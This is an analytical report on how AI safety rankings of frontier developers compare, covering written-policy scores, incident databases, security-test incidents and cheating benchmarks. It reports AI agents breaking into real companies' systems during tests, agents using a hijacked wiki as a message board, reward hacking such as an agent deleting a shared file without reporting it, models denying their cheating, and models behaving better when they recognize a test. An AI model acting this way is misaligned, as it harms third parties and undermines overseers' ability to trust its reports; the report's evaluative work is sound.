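The White House study offers a partial check on this result. It ranks the four companies it shares with both lists in the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, which has a correlation of 0.6 with SaferAI's order and 0.4 with AI Lab Watch's. The study and AI Lab Watch both looked at actions, but the study's ranking was closer to SaferAI's than to AI Lab Watch's, though with four companies the difference could easily be chance. The study and AI Lab Watch both place Google above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order, so this is the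 best-supported change in the comparison. Whether OpenAI belongs above or below Google DeepMind depends on which actions a rater counts.

All three sets of scores are based on evidence from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show who leads at the end of 2026.

### How much the scores still depend on documents

Both action-based ratings rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had released, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer, since "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". But it also means that a company can raise its score by changing only what it publishes.

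Sometimes the evidence of an action is another statement or agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft earned credit for protecting model weights partly because both said they had created a secure research environment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when something else the company did worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

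A company that publishes nothing about a practice gets the same zero as one that does not follow it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without leaving public evidence. It may have good reason to keep quiet about its defenses against theft, or may not be allowed to disclose what it has told a government. They still think companies that made such prominent public promises should be judged on what they disclose. This rule is sensible for encouraging openness, but it makes a low score hard to interpret as a measure of safety.

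Stein-Perlman ran into the same problem with the 2024 scorecard. Stein-Perlman's *Questions for labs* is a long list of questions for developers, many about safety practices with no known public information. The companies had barely responded when Stein-Perlman sent them the questions privately. After publication, an Anthropic employee supplied corrections and two facts that had not been public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then. Anthropic's score rose because the employee replied, since its practices had not changed.

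The 2025 scorecard also partly rewards openness. The categories for safety research and for sharing information on risks carry 22% of the weight, but they account for 42% to 45% of the points that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned, and more than three quarters of the points that Meta and xAI earned. This is only partly a fault, since publishing research is itself a useful action that can help other developers make their models safer.

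Outsiders can sometimes check a report of something a company has done straight away. Researchers could rerun Meta's cyber tests, for example, and show that the published result was far too low. Nobody can run the same kind of check on a promise about a model that does not exist yet. Action-based scores therefore depend less on a company's word than written-policy scores do, at least where someone has the access and time to check.

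Silence makes a company look better when a rater counts misconduct. Stein-Perlman kept a page of integrity incidents, such as broken promises and misleading statements, and explained in a comment on AI Lab Watch's *New page* that OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them partly because they said more and made more commitments. Stein-Perlman knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal affairs, because the company never talked about safety, but cautioned readers not to take this as a sign that it was trustworthy. Stein-Perlman had originally planned to compare the companies' integrity on the page too, but had too little confidence in such judgments to do so.

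## How far incident records and model tests can be trusted

Incidents are stronger evidence of a developer's conduct than promises, but counting them can give a misleading score. The number of incidents on a developer's record rises with the harm its products do, but also with the number of people who use them, press attention, and the developer's willingness to investigate itself.

### Equal harm, unequal counts

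Two hypothetical developers, Larch and Rowan, make products that cause serious harms at the same rate, ten a year per million users. Larch has 400 million users and Rowan has 40 million. Because Larch is famous, journalists report 2% of the harms its products cause, compared with 1% for Rowan. Larch also searches its own logs and publishes another 1% of the harms, while Rowan doesn't search its logs.

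| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 40 million |
| Serious harms per million users | 10 | 10 |
| Serious harms in total | 4,000 | 400 |
| Harms that journalists report | 80 | 4 |
| Harms that the company finds and publishes | 40 | 0 |
| **Incidents on record** | **120** | **4** |

Larch's record is 30 times as long as Rowan's. Larch's larger user base accounts for a factor of ten, press attention for a factor of two, and its own searches for a factor of 1.5, which together explain the whole difference. Dividing by the number of users still makes Larch look three times as harmful, with 0.3 recorded incidents per million users against Rowan's 0.1. If Rowan's products were twice as harmful per user as Larch's, Rowan would have eight incidents on record and would still look safer, even per user. To correct for this, a rater would need to know what share of each company's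 harms goes unrecorded.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route from a harm to an incident database as a funnel with five filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. Biases at each stage multiply. If one developer's incidents pass each filter 80% of the time and another's 60% of the time, the database will contain 33% of the first developer's incidents and 8% of the second's.

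Incident records also favor some kinds of harm. They are more likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person with the means to complain than slow harm spread over many people. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that incident records favor acute, legally visible events. A developer whose chatbot gradually made millions of users more isolated could therefore have fewer recorded incidents than one whose chatbot sent a single shocking message.

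Companies' own figures have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, points out that the number of accounts Anthropic bans partly reflects how much it invests in detection. A rise in bans could mean more abuse or better detection.

### What the databases count

Three counts of incidents by company each rank a different frontier developer highest. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted which companies had deployed the systems in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports. Tesla led with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook (now Meta) with 36, Google with 28 and OpenAI with 20. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same database but counts the companies alleged to have developed the systems. OpenAI comes first with 14%, ahead of Meta with 10%. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger,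 Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and linked each to the companies that provided or deployed the system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the most, followed by OpenAI.

Meta and OpenAI rank in opposite order in the first two counts, probably in large part because one counts deployers and the other counts developers. When criminals run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, Meta is easy to identify, but the maker of the tool that produced the video often isn't. MIT's tracker lists the developer as unknown for almost half of its incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't link any company to 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. OpenAI's four-point lead over Meta is small compared with the share of incidents missing a company name, and filling in those names could easily reverse it.

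Growth in a company's incident count is also hard to interpret. MIT notes that OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI gained a huge number of users and a lot of press attention at the same time, so the rise doesn't show whether the company had become less careful.

Most of these incidents also have little to do with the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. The most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker is generating deepfake videos. Alphabet's incidents include changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. That may be a serious harm, but it is weak evidence of how Google would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

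Incident totals are a poor basis for ranking developers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often they occur. Individual entries are more useful because they can lead a rater to documented cases, and the rater can then judge how serious each case was and how the company responded.

### Security tests that reached real companies

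Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems by giving them practice targets. In several tests that became public in 2026, models got into real organizations' systems instead. These cases matter more for a safety ranking than most incidents in databases, but they would barely show up in an incident count, because MIT classifies only 2% of recorded incidents as happening before a product's release.

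On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

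Anthropic's count later rose to four because in August the company found an incident from January in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. From January until the end of July, Anthropic's public record included no incident of this kind, although at least one had already happened. A ranking that deducted a point per incident would have penalized Anthropic for continuing to search.

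A clean result also means less when the search is small. Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 runs. A developer with the same underlying rate that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding none. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left internet access open. A developer that used a different partner might have found nothing, regardless of how its models would have behaved with the same error.

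### What to infer from a disclosure

When a company searches for incidents and discloses them, a rater learns that the company looked and that it has a problem, but not whether its rivals have the same problem. The rater should score the search, the containment failure and the model's behavior separately. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also judges that the models behaved badly once they were online, so the configuration error does not fully excuse the incidents.

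A company's first account of an incident can be too favorable to the company. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real. It attributed the earlier claim partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A rater who wants both speed and accuracy should update the score when a company corrects its account, without treating the correction as a new offense.

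Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the announcement reflected real worry or was marketing, since a report that a model broke into three companies also advertises its abilities. Marketing may have been part of the motive, but it explains the September assessment less well. That assessment made Anthropic's models look less trustworthy and stated that the company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

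Evidence from outsiders does not depend on a company's willingness to disclose it. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during its tests. The agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access. The incident therefore counts against the model's behavior but not against Anthropic's containment. The absence of other developers from the report is informative only if the institute ran the same tests on their models.

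A late disclosure is direct evidence of a company's conduct. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. If so, a ranking should penalize the delay even if the incident did little damage.

Accounts that outsiders have checked deserve more weight. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks,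 with access to transcripts from outside the incident period. But both companies chose to grant this access, so it belongs partly with disclosed actions.

Meta's and Google's confirmations show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. To compare how often it happens, a rater would need to know how many tests each company had checked, and how thoroughly. A company that reports nothing may not have looked, so its score for this part of the record should be "unknown" rather than "clean".

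Incentives are another reason for this rule. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found only 33 of them (1.7%) reported there. Companies can disclose incidents elsewhere, as Anthropic did, but few seem eager to tell investors about them. If rankings deduct points for every incident a company admits and treat silence as a clean record, companies will have even less reason to look for incidents.

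### The same test for every developer

Model tests avoid much of this problem. If Larch's and Rowan's models were tested on the same tasks, their scores would not depend on the number of users or press attention, and neither company could improve its result by declining to search its logs.

The results can also reflect a company's choices. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' cheating depends not only on their raw ability but also substantially on how developers train them, including the training meant to make them behave well. A developer therefore bears some responsibility for a high cheating rate.

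Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system, or crosses a boundary, instead of doing the job properly. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

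The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table gives nine of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
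| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top deserve caution. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) just excludes the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but those scores are uncertain too. The gap between any of these four models and Grok 4.7 is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

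### Which model stands for the company

Google DeepMind's place depends on which of its models a rater chooses. With Gemini 4 Neon, the order of the four companies in the table is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind drops below xAI. Anthropic's place is also less secure than it looks, because Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

This choice changes how closely the test results match the earlier rankings. The table shows the rank correlations for the four companies, with Meta removed from the earlier rankings.

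| Google DeepMind's model | Correlation with SaferAI (written policy) | Correlation with AI Lab Watch (disclosed action) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 0 |

Whichever Google model is used, results on the cheating test agree better with the written-policy scores than with the scores for disclosed action, mainly because OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind in both SaferAI's study and the test. This is weak support for written policy as a guide to behavior, because the comparison covers only four companies and the earlier rankings used evidence from 2025. Switching between the Google models also changes the correlation with the disclosed-action scores by 0.4, the difference between modest agreement and none.

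A buyer can avoid the problem by looking up the specific model. For a ranking of companies, the fairest method might be to average each company's results across its models, weighted by usage, but this would require usage figures. Using each company's newest flagship would reward recent improvement but ignore older or cheaper models that customers still use. Using the worst model on sale would ignore recent improvement and penalize companies for keeping more models available. Without usage figures, reporting a range, such as 8.0% to 62.8% for Google DeepMind, is more honest than reporting a single number.

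The order also changes from one test to another. The UK institute ran each model 475 times in its cyber tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. The Anthropic model cheated less often than all three OpenAI models, which reverses Gray Swan's order for the two companies' newest models. Chance could easily explain the gap between 9.1% and 11.4%, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 9.1% and 14.1%.

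In its own tests, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, Forkast reported. A later OpenAI model now has the best score on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's models may have improved a great deal, or the tests may measure different things. Either way, a single release can make a ranking based on model tests out of date.

Google DeepMind ranks higher on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that benchmark. A company's overall rank would therefore depend on how much weight a rater gave each hazard.

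Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The other model test, which Artificial Analysis also launched on December 1, measures whether models refuse harmful requests. It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which checks whether common tricks can get around refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where much depends on context.

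A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful ones but be useless. The index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If refusals hypothetically counted twice as much, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% and answered every harmless request would also score 90, although it would comply with three times as many harmful requests. A rater concerned with severe misuse should look at the refusal rate separately.

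Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the separate safety filters a company might add. This is a realistic test for misuse, because a determined user could also run a downloaded model without those filters. But the index therefore compares some companies' full products with other companies' models without added filters, so a low score for an open-weight model partly reflects the decision to release the weights.

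The index is a live leaderboard. Like Gray Swan's tracker, it ranks models rather than companies, so anyone using it to rank developers has to choose a model to represent each one and record the date.

### What tests can miss

Models may recognize a test and behave better during it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

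peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison used a single environment. On a broader set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws in its scoring, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. They tie on Gray Swan's test, so there is no sign that Fable 5.2 gained an advantage over Opus 5.5 there by recognizing the scenarios. Both models' scores could still be too low.

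The wording of a task can matter just as much. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its own ability. In all 20 attempts, Astra used an available chess program and didn't disclose it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. The original result may partly reflect a different interpretation of the rules, though that doesn't explain why Astra didn't mention the program. Cheating rates are therefore most useful when the rules are clear.

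Someone also has to decide whether a run counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Asking the model is unreliable too, since the UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into the tasks that software can detect automatically. This makes the counts more reliable, but if peralice is right, planted shortcuts are also the kind the newest models recognize best.

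A test covers only the situations its designers thought of, however accurately it is scored. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. It then built one. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic learned what to test from the incidents, so a ranking that used only standard tests would have missed the problem until someone added a test for it.

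Model tests also don't measure the company's own conduct. OpenAI has the best score on Gray Swan's cheating test, and it would have the same score whether it had disclosed the wiki incident within a day or after months.

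## Which developers change places within one index

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a single panel grades companies' safety frameworks and, separately, the harm their products do, at the same time and on the same letter scale. This reduces a problem with comparing one rater's view of a company's promises with another's view of its behavior, which is that the two may also disagree because they have different standards or looked in different years.

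### How the panel arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3 and sorted it into grading sheets for six domains. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. Most of it was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Because of the June cutoff, the grades do not reflect the July disclosures about models that broke into real companies during security tests.

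Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator matters, so one might treat a lawsuit as decisive while another looks mainly at test scores. Reviewers grade only domains in their own field, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

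The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators, like safety frameworks, or ten, like information sharing.

Reviewers grade each company against fixed descriptions, not against the other companies, so all nine could get the same grade. For current harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly controlled, and an F means widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms.

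| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
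| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies fail it, so the grade does little to distinguish companies in the lower half of the table. Governance covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.

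Two of the six domains are suited to comparing policy with outcomes. The safety frameworks domain comes closest to scoring written policy, and the institute says the current harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The other four domains mostly mix disclosed actions with promises.

The frameworks domain measures more than written policy, though. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published a framework, yet each got a D-. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing joint industry commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

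### Two orders from one panel

The next table ranks the companies on these two domains, with places averaged for ties as before.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Place | Current harms | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | 1 | B- (2.7) | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | 2 | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | 3 | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | 4 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 |
| xAI | D (1.0) | 5 | F (0) | 8.5 |
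| Z.ai | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | 8.5 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F (0) | 8.5 | F (0) | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.74. Most of that agreement comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which beat the other six companies in both domains. Among those six, the correlation is only about 0.06, so a better framework is almost no indication that a company's products do less harm.

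Even the 0.06 correlation depends on Mistral, which is joint last in both domains. Among the other five companies the correlation is -0.38, so those with better frameworks tended to have worse harms grades. Five companies are too few to establish a general rule, but nothing here suggests that a better framework goes with less harm.

The order hardly changes among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five companies that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also ranked. The correlation for these five is 0.97, and it is below 1 only because OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on harms. Nearly all the changes in rank come from Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek moving past Meta and xAI.

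The scores of those five developers change more than their order does. Meta has about 63% of Anthropic's score on frameworks and about 26% on harms, and it dropped by a similar amount between SaferAI's scores and AI Lab Watch's. Meta therefore does much better on written policy than on conduct in both comparisons, but for different reasons. AI Lab Watch marked it down mainly on risk assessment, while the institute's panel objected to harm to children.

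### How much weight a change of place takes

A break-even weight is the share of the total score that conduct must make up before one developer overtakes another. If a ranking uses only these two domains and gives harms a share *w* of the total, each company's score is (1 − *w*) times its frameworks grade plus *w* times its harms grade.

xAI has 1.0 for frameworks and 0 for harms, so its score is 1 − *w*. Z.ai has 0.7 and 1.7, which gives 0.7 + *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.15, and above that Z.ai is ahead. Alibaba has the same letters as Z.ai, so its break-even weights are the same too.

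| Change of place | Break-even weight for harms | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai and Alibaba pass xAI | 15% | Just above 0% to about 37% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba pass Meta | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| DeepSeek passes xAI | 59% | 23% to nearly 100% |

With equal weights, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba tie at 1.2. Each of the top three companies has a higher letter grade than all six lower companies in both domains, so none of the six passes them at any weight. Anthropic stays first at every weight.

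The last column is needed because the Summer 2026 report gives only letters for the domains. The 2025 editions also printed the numbers, which show that the Future of Life Institute rounds down. In the Winter 2025 table, for instance, Google DeepMind scored 2.68 for risk assessment and got a C+, worth 2.3, because a B- starts at 2.7. A C- could therefore mean any score from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and an F any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

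Rounding down preserves the order of two companies with different letters, so Z.ai did score higher than Meta on harms and lower on frameworks. But rounding makes the weight at which Z.ai overtakes Meta uncertain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C on harms, so their letters don't show which did better. If Google DeepMind did, it could pass OpenAI once harms carried enough weight.

A small change in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. Anthropic's frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B-, but its earlier score was 2.65, so the gain may have been as small as 0.05. A gain that small would fit the reviewers' comments better than a clear improvement would, since one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks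 across the board".

The credit the panel gave companies without a framework also affects the results. If the panel had given Z.ai a 0 for frameworks, as a strict grader of published text would, harms would need a weight of 37% for Z.ai to pass xAI and 63% for it to pass Meta.

In the full index, harms make up about 17% of the score. If that share grew and the other five domains split the rest equally, Z.ai would pass Meta when harms reached between 38% and 49%. The range is narrower here because the overall scores are published to two decimal places, which limits what the hidden domain scores can be.

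xAI's seventh place in the full index does depend on harms. Leaving that domain out, xAI averages between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba between 0.64 and 0.70. The three companies would be roughly level, and xAI might even be ahead.

### Two failing grades with different causes

Four of the nine indicators on current harms are collections of benchmarks, and three cover watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Only the last two, which were new in 2026, cover major incidents and military use.

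The benchmarks test different things. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful output. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM tests for qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a fourth set of tests on honesty and resistance to misuse, in which lower scores are better.

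| Model | Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety | Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

xAI and Mistral both failed, but Mistral came last on all four sets of benchmarks, whereas xAI matched Google DeepMind on three and beat it on the fourth. If benchmarks had decided the grades, xAI would have been close to a C.

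However, two of the Gemini figures look unreliable. Its HELM Safety average leaves out a social bias test with a score of 0.00 on the sheet, probably because the test failed to run. Its AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four of its component scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. Google DeepMind may therefore have been somewhat ahead of xAI on AIR-Bench, but not by enough to explain a gap of two full letter grades.

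The likelier explanation is the sexualized images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that Grok generated about 6,700 of them an hour over one 24-hour period on X, Elon Musk's social network. Researchers estimated that it generated about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 showing children.

xAI's response probably made things worse. On January 4, 2026, X's safety account warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. Eleven days later it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but *The Guardian* found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

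xAI had already failed this domain in Winter 2025, when the institute singled out its results on AIR-Bench. The images therefore did not lower xAI's letter, since there is no grade below F. They probably stopped xAI from rising as its benchmark results improved.

### Which harms belong to the developer

Meta's D- is harder to interpret because reviewers had no results for its main model, Muse Spark, on any of the four sets of benchmarks and had to rely on the other five indicators. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a New Mexico case, with a $375 million penalty, in which a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children.

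The verdict may reveal little about Meta's AI models, because it concerned Meta's platforms and Meta had asked the court before the trial to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The same lawsuit produced more relevant evidence. According to court filings, Meta's chief executive approved letting minors use chatbot companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite warnings from staff. Meta says the state chose documents selectively to give a false picture.

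The break-even weights depend on how reviewers treated this evidence. If Meta had kept its Winter 2025 grade of D+, Z.ai would overtake it only when harms made up 71% of the score, instead of 50%.

Reviewers also had wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google to consider. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards in the months before. The grading sheet also describes OpenAI's decision not to contact the police about a user whose account it had banned. Eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the user's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI's chief executive later apologized, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

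Much of the case against Google concerns Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees. A mother sued both companies after the death of her 14-year-old son and argued that Google was in effect a co-creator of the product. Google says Character.AI designed and ran its own models. The companies settled that case and four others in 2026. A separate lawsuit blames Gemini, Google's own chatbot, for the death of a 36-year-old man. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

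The dispute over Anthropic is about what a customer did. *The Washington Post* reported that the US military may have used Claude, through a targeting system built with the software company Palantir, in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

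Reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but praised its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal had led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's harms score still rose, from 2.43 in Winter 2025 to at least 2.7.

The panel does not seem to have applied the military indicator evenly. The institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral also have defense partnerships. If reviewers had examined every company as closely, Anthropic's lead might have been larger, because some of the others set fewer public limits on military use.

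These disputes all depend on how much responsibility a developer has for what other people do with its products. Reviewers had no common rule for deciding this, so two harms grades may differ partly because reviewers used different rules. Z.ai and Alibaba faced fewer such questions, and their C- grades are probably due more to good benchmark results.

### What changed since 2025

OpenAI had the best harms grade in the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, higher than Anthropic's. The table gives the scores for both 2025 editions and the letter grades for 2026.

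| Company | Frameworks, Summer 2025 | Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Harms, Summer 2025 | Harms, Winter 2025 | Harms, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.15 | 2.65 | B- | 2.80 | 2.43 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 2.55 | C+ | 3.00 | 1.77 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.50 | 2.45 | C | 2.50 | 2.10 | C |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.62 | C- | 1.65 | 1.33 | D- |
| xAI | 1.50 | 1.50 | D | 1.50 | 0.57 | F |
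| Z.ai | 0 | 0.88 | D- | 1.00 | 1.00 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.55 | F | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- |
| Alibaba | – | 0.55 | D- | – | 1.43 | C- |

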